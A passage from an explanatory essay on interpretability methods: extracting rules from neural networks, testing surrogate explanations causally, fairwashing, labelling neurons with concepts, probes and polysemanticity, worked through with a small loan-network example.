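Some researchers change the network to make it easier to translate into rules. In *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers whose neurons output only two values, so that a truth table can describe each neuron exactly. They still approximated each layer with a limited number of rules to keep the result readable. These layerwise rules matched the networks better than rules fitted to the whole network as a black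 box.

In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) pushes the weights towards −1, 0 and 1 during training. With suitable biases and outputs limited to the range from 0 to 1, each neuron then computes a formula in Łukasiewicz logic, where statements can be partly true. In this logic "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1), which is what h₁ computes from job and home in the loan network. The score is not such a formula, because it weights h₁ by 2 and can exceed 1. On MONK-3, a small benchmark, a two-variable formula extracted from one such network was 97.2% accurate. None of the three training strategies was best on all six of Leandro's datasets, and one of them failed on data with many relevant features. If every neuron computes a Łukasiewicz formula, the extracted formula gives the same outputs as the network, so there is no need to estimate its fidelity. But the method builds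 new networks and cannot explain one that a lender already uses.

### Querying the network from outside

Pedagogical methods apply to any model that returns answers, even if nobody can inspect its weights. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presents Trepan, the best-known early pedagogical method, which grows a decision tree that imitates the network.

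An ordinary tree-building program has less data to work with after each split. After five even splits, a sample of 1,000 applicants leaves about 31 in each branch, which is too few to choose the sixth split well. Trepan generates additional examples at each branch. It draws a random value for every feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions that lead to the branch, and records the network's output. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 real and generated examples to choose each split. A split can also be an M-of-N test, which is satisfied when at least M of its N conditions hold.

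Trepan also decides where to grow the tree next. It expands the branch with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch. This is the branch where the tree currently disagrees with the network most often. A branch stops growing when, with high probability, nearly all the inputs in it receive the same answer, and the whole tree stops at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

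The extra queries have a causal advantage because they are, in effect, random interventions on the inputs. Suppose the analyst has records of only 20 applicants to the loan network. There is a 36% chance that car and job match in all 20, in which case no tree fitted to those records can show which of the two the network uses. Trepan draws the two values independently, so they differ in about half of its queries, and it quickly becomes clear from the answers that the job matters and the car does not. The disadvantage is that some of Trepan's 15 queries may use combinations that never occur among real applicants.

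On four datasets, Trepan's trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of the test examples. They were also more accurate than trees fitted directly to the data. For recognising protein-coding DNA, Trepan's tree was right 91.4% of the time with 10 questions, compared with 90.3% for an ordinary tree with 155. For promoters, Trepan's tree matched the true answers slightly more often (87.6%) than it matched the network's answers (85.7%).

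Some later tree surrogates learn from the network's probabilities instead of its final answers. In the loan network, for example, the rule "accept if x₂" reproduces every decision, but its best prediction of the score is 2 for people with a job and 0 for everyone else, which accounts for only two-thirds of the variation in the applicants' scores. A tree fitted to the score would add a question about the home and produce three rules: no job, 0 points; a job but no home, 1 point; a job and a home, 3 points. These rules give the correct effects of both inputs, although h₁ is still missing. Fitting the score seems clearly better for answering "by how much" questions, but rules fitted to the decision are shorter and describe what actually happens to the applicant.

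The inputs used to measure fidelity matter just as much. Real examples not used to fit the rules show how well the rules will predict the network's answers for similar people. Training examples, which Towell and Shavlik used, tend to give higher fidelity. Independently drawn inputs test more strictly whether the rules use the right features. For example, the rule that the loan network accepts car owners drops from 95% fidelity to 50% if car, job and home vary independently. Reporting both figures takes little extra work.

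El Mekkaoui and colleagues list two further measures. Completeness is the share of inputs that at least one rule covers. Consistency is the extent to which the rules give the same answers when the network is retrained. Low consistency is a reason for caution when using the rules to learn about the world, but if the retrained network behaves differently, its rules should differ too.

Reading the weights is most useful when the question concerns the network's internal parts, which purely pedagogical rules don't include. It is also useful when the architecture translates cleanly into logic, as in Burkhardt and colleagues' binary networks. For a question about inputs alone, querying the network is usually simpler, and the analyst can test any doubtful rule with more queries.

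### Rules for one decision

A complete rule set for a large network may be too long to read. Local methods explain one decision with a rule that only has to hold for similar inputs. The best-known is Anchors, by Ribeiro and colleagues, which judges a rule A for an input x by two quantities:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) ∣ z satisfies A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

Here z is a randomly drawn input. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the rule applies to, and precision is the share of those inputs that receive the same answer as x. Anchors searches for the high-precision rule with the greatest coverage.

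For an accepted applicant with a car, a job and a home, the rule "has a job" has 100% precision and 50% coverage. Adding "and a home" leaves precision at 100% but halves coverage, so the shorter rule is preferable. If z is drawn from the real applicants, "has a car" would also meet a 95% precision requirement. Like fidelity, precision measures agreement on a chosen distribution, and the choice of distribution can affect which feature the explanation cites to the applicant.

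LORE, another local method, generates inputs near the one being explained using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates. It fits a small decision tree to the network's answers on these inputs, then returns a rule for the decision and changes that would reverse it. For our applicant, these might be "accepted because of the job" and "rejected without the job". The second predicts the result of an intervention, and a single query can check it.

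### Rules from language models

Language models are much harder to describe with rules, because their inputs are long texts and their hidden neurons have no obvious names. These models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use attention layers to let each token take in information from earlier ones. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from the attention layers of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. Each set of rules predicts when one feature, found by a sparse autoencoder, becomes active, rather than predicting the model's answers.

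Friedman and colleagues derived the rules from the model's weights. For a pair of input features, one at the current token and one at an earlier token, they calculated how strongly the pair attracts attention and whether the earlier feature then raises or lowers the output feature. Pairs that raise it give skip-gram rules, such as "a Canadian city, then later 'speaks', promotes 'English'", while pairs that lower it give absence rules, such as "English" becoming less likely if the city is Montreal. Counting rules depend on how often a word appears. To keep the search manageable, they considered 10,000 pairs for each output feature and ranked them by their weights or by their estimated influence on a small set of texts.

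About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features fairly well, but the descriptions were worse in later layers. The test was also rather easy, because the rules only had to separate the 100 texts in which a feature was most active from 100 in which it was completely inactive, with no cases in between.

Absence rules applied to more than a quarter of the features even in the first layer. One feature seemed to respond to the ends of web addresses, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text suppressed it. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate this feature most would probably miss the exception, because those texts lack the suppressing word. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the suppression in the first layer by adding a distracting word to the start of a text up to four times. The average activation fell further with each copy.

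Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, connect rules to the model's behaviour more directly. Their method, MechaRule, first finds neurons whose ablation changes whether the model succeeds at a task. For each neuron, it then extracts a rule that predicts which inputs will show this effect. A language model helps propose the rules' conditions, such as "the first operand is divisible by 3".

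Three models solved arithmetic problems with numbers up to 299. Sovrano and colleagues counted a rule as good if its predictions on unseen problems correlated at 0.70 or higher with the actual effects of ablation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Problems solved | Influential neurons found | Neurons with a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
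| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

Of the 485 neurons, 241 received a good rule, but the models differed greatly. Nearly half of the good rules come from GPT-J, which could hardly do the task. The result for Qwen2-7B is more impressive, since most of its influential neurons affect the answer under conditions that a person can read.

To save time, MechaRule ablates neurons in groups and searches only the groups that show an effect. Sovrano and colleagues checked this search in part of Qwen2-7B, where they could test every candidate neuron. It had found 120 of the 160 neurons whose ablation makes right answers wrong, including all 48 with the largest effects, but only 11 of the 168 whose ablation makes wrong answers right. The rules predict whether an answer will change from right to wrong or the reverse, but like "accept if x₂", they don't specify how far the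 underlying scores move.

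## Testing whether the inputs named in a rule drive the output

An extracted rule reads like a causal statement. "Accept if the applicant has a car" suggests that having a car leads to acceptance, but the rule's 95% fidelity comes from the correlation between having a car and having a job. An analyst can discover this without seeing the weights by setting the car input in each real application by coin flip, leaving job and home unchanged, and giving the altered application to both the network and the rule. None of the network's decisions change, but the rule's answers now follow the coin flips and match the network's only half the time.

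The same test works for inputs the rule leaves out. If the rule doesn't include the job, but randomising the job changes the network's decisions, the rule is missing a cause.

| Rule | Fidelity on real applicants | After randomising the car | After randomising the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if car | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Accept if car and job | 97.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Accept if job | 100% | 100% | 100% |

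The rule with both inputs is probably the most misleading. It has higher fidelity than the car rule and includes the true cause, but it adds a condition that has no effect on the network's output.

*Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) describes a general version of the test called quantitative input influence, which Datta and colleagues introduced in 2016. For a model m and an input list x, the influence of input i is

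E[m(x) − m(x with input i redrawn)]

where the new value comes from that input's overall distribution, independently of the other inputs. For an applicant with a car, a job and a home, the influences on the loan score are 0, 1.5 and 1. These are half the effects of setting each input to 0, because half of the redraws return the original value. The measure shows whether the network uses an input, but anyone who wants the effect of a particular change should make that change.

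Fidelity fails here because it weights each combination of inputs by how often it occurs. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that observing and setting are equivalent once they cover all of a model's inputs. A rule that matched the loan network on all eight combinations of car, job and home would therefore predict every intervention on the inputs correctly. But applicants whose car and job inputs differ make up 5% of the real applicants and 50% of the altered ones. All the car rule's errors fall in this group, so its error rate also rises tenfold. More generally, if no combination is more than K times as common in the test as in the data, then

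error in the test ≤ K × error on the data

For the car test, K is 10, so a rule needs 99.5% fidelity on real applicants to guarantee 95% fidelity in the test. K increases as the match between car and job gets closer.

### Perfect fidelity with the wrong input

If two inputs always match, even perfect fidelity guarantees nothing. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with a model that has two inputs. The input x₁ follows a bell curve around zero, and x₂ always equals x₁. The model and its explanation are

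B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Since x₁ = x₂ in every case that can occur, the model B and the explanation E always give the same answer, and the explanation's fidelity is 100%. But the model uses only x₂, and the explanation uses only x₁. Under the intervention do(x₂ = −1) with x₁ = 1, the model returns 0 while the explanation still predicts 1. If x₂ is a forbidden input, such as race, and x₁ is a permitted one, the explanation makes an objectionable model look acceptable.

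An explanation can deceive even if the permitted inputs don't reproduce the model's output perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a bound on how far an explanation without the forbidden inputs can disagree with the model. The bound is the sum of the error of the best unrestricted explanation, twice the error of the best model that doesn't need the forbidden inputs, and the fidelity lost by explaining that replacement model with permitted inputs only. Suppose the job were forbidden in the loan network. "Accept if job" explains the network exactly, the best replacement is the car rule with an error of 5%, and the car rule needs no further explanation. The bound is 0 + 2 × 5% + 0 = 10%, so an auditor satisfied with 90% fidelity would accept an explanation that leaves out the job.

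Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, and asked 47 law students which of the 37 features a model should use to predict who would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted. The model was itself a set of if-then rules, so some students could judge it directly. They also built three rule sets that imitated it. Each of 41 students saw one of the four rule sets, chosen at random, and answered whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

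| Version shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is much too large to be. The most faithful of the three explanations persuaded almost nobody, so trust did not follow fidelity. The students' written reasons confirm that they looked for race and gender, even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations were correlational and not causal.

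Randomising race in the defendants' records would have shown that the third explanation was wrong, because it implies that no decision would change. A small follow-up is consistent with this. Six other students could ask for explanations of how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one of them trusted the model.

Large language models can also agree more closely on answers than on which parts of the prompt drive them. Researchers who cannot inspect a commercial model sometimes study an open one in its place. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models in pairs on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short texts. They measured how strongly each model favoured one answer and how that preference changed when they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time. The median r², a measure of shared variation, was 0.718 for the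 preferences and 0.451 for the effects of deletions.

The two models' answers agree partly because both models tend to be right. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, r² for the answers was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their correct answer. When both models answered correctly, the gap could reverse. These are older models and simple questions, but the result is a good reason to test the effects of deletions directly instead of inferring them from matching answers.

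### The order of questions in a tree

A decision tree can include the right inputs and still mislead a reader who assumes its first question is the most important. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to elves with a high salary and never to ogres. A regulator requires the bank to publish a decision tree fitted to a sample of its decisions, but lets the bank choose the sample.

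The sample has ten creatures. Three of its six elves and two of its four ogres earn a high salary, so the bank accepts three creatures. The tree-building program chooses each split by Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the answers in a group are:

Gini = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Here p is the share of the group that the bank accepts. The impurity is 0 if everyone in the group gets the same answer and 0.5 if the group is evenly divided. For each possible split, the program averages the impurities of the resulting groups, weighted by group size, and picks the split with the lowest average.

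- **Salary.** Of the five high earners, the bank accepts three, so their impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. It rejects all five low earners, whose impurity is 0. The average is 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.24.
- **Species.** The bank accepts three of the six elves, so their impurity is 0.5. It rejects every ogre, so theirs is 0. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30.

The program therefore puts salary at the top and species below it. A tree with species at the top would give the same decisions but would probably look more discriminatory. If the regulator allows only one question, the tree leaves out species, and "accept if the salary is high" still matches eight of the ten decisions.

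Wilhelm and Zweig prove more generally that if the bank requires a favourable value on every attribute and the attributes are independent, the tree splits first on the attribute whose favourable values are rarest. In the sample, 50% of the creatures have a high salary and 60% are elves, so the tree splits on salary first. Under the same bank policy, a sample with four elves and six ogres, half of each well paid, would give impurities of 0.24 for salary and 0.20 for species, so the tree would split on species first.

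Wilhelm and Zweig regard the two attributes as equally important, because a creature must be an elf and have a high salary to get a loan. The attributes' average effects in the sample differ slightly, though. Changing a creature's species alters the decision for the 50% with a high salary, while changing its salary class alters the decision for the 60% who are elves. So the order of the attributes in the tree isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't show how close the two effects are.

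A regulator could easily detect the complete exclusion of ogres by comparing acceptance rates. It would be harder to detect a policy under which the bank accepts everyone with a top salary, nobody with a low one, and only elves in between. If there are equal numbers of elves and ogres, up to half of all creatures can have a middle salary without species becoming the first split in the tree. At that limit, half the ogres are refused a loan that an elf with the same salary would get.

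### Missing effect sizes and rival explanations

A threshold rule contains no effect size, even if it uses exactly the right inputs. Take any network with the score

y = a·x₂ + b·x₂·x₃

that accepts scores of at least 0.5. The rule "accept if x₂" has perfect fidelity whenever a and a + b are both at least 0.5. The loan network has a = 1 and b = 2. With a = 3 and b = −2, every decision would be the same, but owning a home would lower an employed applicant's score by 2 points instead of raising it by 2. The rule thus leaves open even the direction of the home's effect on the score.

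The data may also not determine which rule to choose. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reviews work on the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for when many models perform almost equally well but use different features or structures. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, in which rule sets of similar accuracy differ widely in how they treat racial groups.

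A company can use this freedom to hide a model's unfairness. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that generates many rule lists imitating an unfair model and scores each by its disagreement with the model, its unfairness and its length. The company can then publish whichever list suits it. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), measured how much fidelity is lost when surrogates are made to look fairer. The surrogates were logistic regressions with less than half the unfairness of the original models, yet fidelity stayed above 92% for census incomes, 96% for bank marketing, 90% for credit defaults and 81% for COMPAS. Fidelity was about as high for people outside the group the surrogates were built to explain. Logistic regressions have a coefficient for every input, so showing coefficients does not by itself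 prevent fairwashing.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) summarises two proposed checks. An auditor can measure the range of unfairness among surrogates of similar fidelity, or compare a surrogate's fidelity across groups of people, although any imperfect surrogate will show some difference. If the auditor can query the model, measuring the disparity on the model itself seems simpler.

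Rival explanations also arise without dishonesty. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, used a simulated problem with just five inputs. They fitted 100 trees to the same random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, at each of three limits on the number of queries per split. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time on average, and raising the limit from 10,000 to a million queries barely changed this. But all 100 trees had the same structure only at the highest limit.

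Even a stable tree can split on inputs that don't drive the model's output. Zhou and colleagues generated their queries by making small random changes to real records, which would leave most of the correlation between car and job intact.

### Fitting coefficients to designed queries

These objections apply to rules fitted to decisions on naturally occurring data. An analyst who can query the network's score can instead choose inputs to separate their effects, and fit a surrogate formula with a coefficient for each effect. I think this is the best defence of surrogates as causal explanations, and it succeeds completely on the loan network.

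With three yes-or-no inputs there are eight possible queries. The analyst runs all of them and fits a formula with a constant, a coefficient for each input, one for each pair and one for all three together. That makes eight equations with eight unknowns, and simple subtraction solves them. Writing y(car, job, home) for the score:

- constant: y(0,0,0) = 0
- job: y(0,1,0) − y(0,0,0) = 1 − 0 = 1
- home: y(0,0,1) − y(0,0,0) = 0 − 0 = 0
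- job and home together: y(0,1,1) − y(0,1,0) − y(0,0,1) + y(0,0,0) = 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2

Every coefficient that involves the car is 0, so the result is

y = x₂ + 2·x₂·x₃

This gives the network's exact effects for every applicant: a job adds 1 + 2x₃ points, a home adds 2x₂ and the car adds nothing.

The formula must include the right kinds of effect. If the analyst leaves out the products, the best fit to the eight queries is y = −0.5 + 2x₂ + x₃. Its coefficients are the correct average effects, but it predicts that a homeowner who loses a job will lose 2 points, when the true loss is 3. The mean squared error of a formula without products is at least 0.25, whatever its coefficients. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this minimum the residual risk, the average error that remains even with the best explanation of the permitted kind.

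A model with twenty yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations, which forces the analyst to compromise. A formula with only single inputs and pairs needs 211 coefficients and far fewer queries, but it assumes that combinations of three or more inputs add little. The measured agreement between a formula and the model also depends on where the analyst checks it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that a surrogate fitted around one input agreed with its model markedly less near that input than across the whole neighbourhood. Most of the sampled points lay farther away, where the fit was better, so they dominated the average.

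Experiments on networks with known contents suggest that the approach extends well beyond eight queries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks on simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. In some simulations, risk rose once a laboratory value passed a threshold, or when two values were both high. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra a tool for running calculations on each network and asked it for a formula. In all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, it recovered the planted relationship at 0.85 to 1.11 times its true strength in the network. It did as well in the 12 runs where it could only query the network as in the runs where it also had the weights.

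### A blinded audit of clinical models

Training on simulated patients produces tidy networks. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a second study with real records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained four kinds of model, including a neural network, to predict each of two outcomes from 25 clinical inputs, then made three flawed copies of each of the eight resulting models. One copy underestimated the risk of a subgroup, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had an implausible jump in risk at some value of age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

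GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. Its tool returned only predictions, as log-odds (the logits of a two-outcome model). For each model, it had to write a formula, list problems and propose surprising relationships. Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

The formulas accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds (R²), compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula that Liu and Yang fitted as an analyst might. The neural networks were the hardest to describe, at 94.1%. These figures come from real patients who joined the trial later, so they have the same weakness as fidelity. A formula could score well even if it attributed one input's effect to another input that usually accompanies it.

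The planted flaws are better causal evidence, because Liu and Yang knew exactly what they had changed. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it as the first problem in 68 of those. All three misses were on the same model, whose reversed risk factor had the smallest original effect. But the flaws were large, and the prompt described the three kinds of problem to look for. A script written to search for those three kinds found all 24 flaws. The study therefore shows that queries can locate and measure such flaws, but it does not show how well a language model would find a kind of flaw that the prompt had not described.

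The audits also produced many doubtful reports. Of the 1,089 reported problems the program could check, 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance, which for jumps and subgroups required an average effect of at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale. Liu and Yang re-examined the failures and found that most described something real but small, usually a minor step in a tree-based model. Some others held for at least 5% of patients. The program could not find the remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, in the models. Since each report is a claim about the model's behaviour, further queries can identify the false ones.

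Querying a model cannot show whether a pattern in it also holds for patients. GPT-6 Astra proposed 601 unexpected relationships from the unflawed models, and 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also held in the training data, 33% held in later patients, about the same as the 30% of those found by an ordinary regression search.

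Designed queries can identify which inputs drive the output and how large their effects are, but the resulting formulas are hard to read. The median formula in the audit had 128 terms, of which about 25 were products of two inputs, while the analyst's formula had 42. To find the effect of age for one patient, a doctor would have to collect every term that contains age and insert the patient's other values. Querying the model at two ages would be quicker. A program that searches for unusual patterns can still use a long formula, but a person gets little of the overview that a short rule provides.

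Even an exact formula omits the network's internal parts. The loan network computes its score with h₁ and h₂, but a network with a single hidden neuron would produce the same scores:

y = max(0, 3x₂ + 2x₃ − 2)

Querying the two networks with chosen inputs gives the same formula for both, y = x₂ + 2·x₂·x₃. Both networks score an applicant with a job and a home at 3. Setting h₁ to 0 in the loan network lowers that score to 1, while setting the other network's only neuron to 0 lowers it to 0.

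## Assigning meanings to neurons and layers

The loan network's hidden neurons are easy to name because we wrote their equations: h₁ means "job and home", h₂ means "job" and h₃ means "car". Neurons in a trained network have no such names, so researchers infer their meanings by comparing each neuron's activations with properties of the inputs.

### Matching single neurons with concepts

Many image classifiers use convolutional units, which apply the same weights at every position in the image. Each unit therefore produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the image it is active. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, label units by comparing these maps with image regions that people have outlined and named. Their image collection covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The method treats each unit as follows:

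1. It finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, across all images and positions.
2. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, it counts the pixels that are both marked and part of the concept's region, and divides by the number that are either. Both counts run over the whole collection. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
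4. It labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, as long as this exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a dog covers 100 pixels of an image and a unit marks 40 pixels, 30 of them on the dog. The union is 100 + 40 − 30 = 110 pixels. In a second image, a dog covers 50 pixels and the unit marks 10, all outside the dog, so the union is 60. Over both images, the IoU for "dog" is (30 + 0) / (110 + 60) ≈ 0.18.

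The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the marks and the concept cover the same number of pixels, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough. But the threshold in step 1 also limits how high the score can go. A unit that marks 0.5% of the pixels cannot score above 0.05 for a concept that covers 10% of them, even if every marked pixel falls on the concept. A low IoU can therefore mean that the unit matches the concept poorly or just that the concept covers many pixels.

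Bau and colleagues took AlexNet units that people had already managed to interpret and asked crowd workers whether each unit's labels described the image patches that activated it most. In the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

Network Dissection can find only concepts that someone has outlined in the images. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues draw labels from a much larger vocabulary, a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia classes. Their approach is neurosymbolic because a logical reasoning program chooses the labels, rather than another neural network. They trained a classifier on ten kinds of scene and studied the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. For each neuron, the program looked for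 a class that fits the images that activate the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum and excludes those that activate it to at most 20%.

They then searched Google Images for each label and counted the label as confirmed if more than 80% of the new images activated the neuron. Of the 64 neurons, 20 passed and 14 had never been active. One neuron labelled "cross_walk" was active for 88.7% of the crosswalk images and 28.9% of the others. Despite this clear difference, the neuron would be a poor crosswalk detector. If 5% of all images showed a crosswalk, only about 14% of the images that activate it would show one.

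The new images were essential because the label "paper towels, jar" had separated one neuron's original images almost perfectly, yet none of the new images found under that label activated the neuron. The neuron labelled "building" passed, with 89.0% of the images found under its label activating it, but 72.3% of the other images did too, and the difference was not statistically significant in a further set of images. When Dalal and colleagues had GPT-4 propose the labels instead, 27 passed, perhaps because labels such as "Kitchen" and "Street Scene" are broader.

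### Reading a concept from several neurons

A concept may also be spread over many neurons. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, far fewer than the 1,197 concepts in the image collection. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, therefore learn a weight for every unit and mark a pixel as part of the concept if

w₁·1[A₁ > T₁] + w₂·1[A₂ > T₂] + … > 0

Here Aₖ is unit k's activation at that pixel and Tₖ is its top-0.5% threshold. With weights of 2, 1.5 and −4, for example, a pixel counts as "dog" if at least one of the first two units is active there and the third is not.

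On images not used to learn the weights, these combinations outperformed the best single unit on average, and by up to four times for some colours. When Fong and Vedaldi limited how many units a combination could use, performance at outlining concepts peaked at 8 units for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They replaced the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with such mixtures, using a rotation that the next layer could exactly undo. The network's outputs would stay the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Training had evidently aligned some units with concepts, or the mixtures would have matched just as many. The result also means that two networks can compute the same function and have very different numbers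 of units that match concepts.

A probe tests only whether a layer's activations reveal a property of the input, and it doesn't need outlined regions. The analyst runs the network on labelled inputs, records the layer's activations and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from most of them. The probe's score is its accuracy on the rest. Dalal and colleagues, for example, trained a linear and a non-linear probe for each concept on their 64 activations and held back 20% of the images for testing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to look for properties such as sentence length and grammatical categories in language models.

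On the loan network, a probe on h₃ predicts car ownership with 100% accuracy. It also predicts employment with 95% accuracy, because the two match for 95% of applicants. A probe on h₂ predicts employment with 100% accuracy and car ownership with 95%.

The larger the probe, the harder its accuracy is to interpret. Suppose we probe the loan network's hidden layer for whether an applicant's car and job inputs differ. Always answering "no" is right for 95% of applicants and uses no activations. A linear probe can reach 97.5% by answering "yes" when h₃ is greater than h₂, which identifies the applicants with a car and no job. A probe with two hidden neurons of its own can compute max(0, h₂ − h₃) + max(0, h₃ − h₂) and reach 100%. But the loan network never compares car with job, so the probe must be doing the comparison. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, to report the accuracy possible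 without activations alongside theirs, and to check how few neurons a probe needs.

A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. No probe can predict home ownership from this hidden layer with more than 75% accuracy, because none of the three neurons depends on the home input when the applicant has no job. Everything that affects the score passes through this layer, so owning a home cannot affect the score of someone without a job. This argument is weaker for a large network, where a probe may fail because it is too simple or had too little data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) points out that a successful probe does not show how the model uses the information, and the loan network does not use the information in h₃ at all.

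### Descriptions written by a language model

Concept lists and probes require someone to decide in advance what to look for. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 propose the meanings instead, as they explain in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 first reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short description. A language model then simulates the neuron by predicting its activation at every token of other texts from the description alone. The score is the Pearson correlation r between the predicted and real activations:

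r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(âₜ − â̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(âₜ − â̄)²]

Here aₜ is the real activation at token t, âₜ is the prediction, and ā and â̄ are their averages. If the real activations are 0, 8, 0 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97. Doubling all the predictions would not change the correlation, so even a perfect score doesn't mean the description predicts activations of the right size.

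Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons were active on all the texts that matched their descriptions and on no others, and found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions. Researchers still use the method and its score. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) uses the same correlation to score descriptions that a team of AI agents writes for neurons with several meanings.

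### Neurons with several meanings

Short descriptions often fail because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper found that the unit detects whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, not some subtle property that they share. Such neurons make it difficult to trace causes through a network, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between concepts.

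One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Suppose neuron n₁ is active (with value 1) for academic citations and Korean text, and n₂ is active for dialogue and Korean text. Both neurons are polysemantic, but together they distinguish all three features:

- citation = max(0, n₁ − n₂)
- dialogue = max(0, n₂ − n₁)
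- Korean = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

If a text contains a citation and dialogue, both neurons are active and these formulas wrongly indicate Korean. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only in the first situation, the model can predict that word with certainty, but in the other three it can do no better than give each remaining word a probability of ⅓. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is then ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on in two of the situations, the model can always narrow the prediction to two equally likely words, which lowers the loss to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the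 neuron with two meanings.

Sparse autoencoders try to recover cleaner features from a layer after training. For a list of activations a, the autoencoder computes feature activations fᵢ and uses them to rebuild a:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·(a − b) + cᵢ)

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

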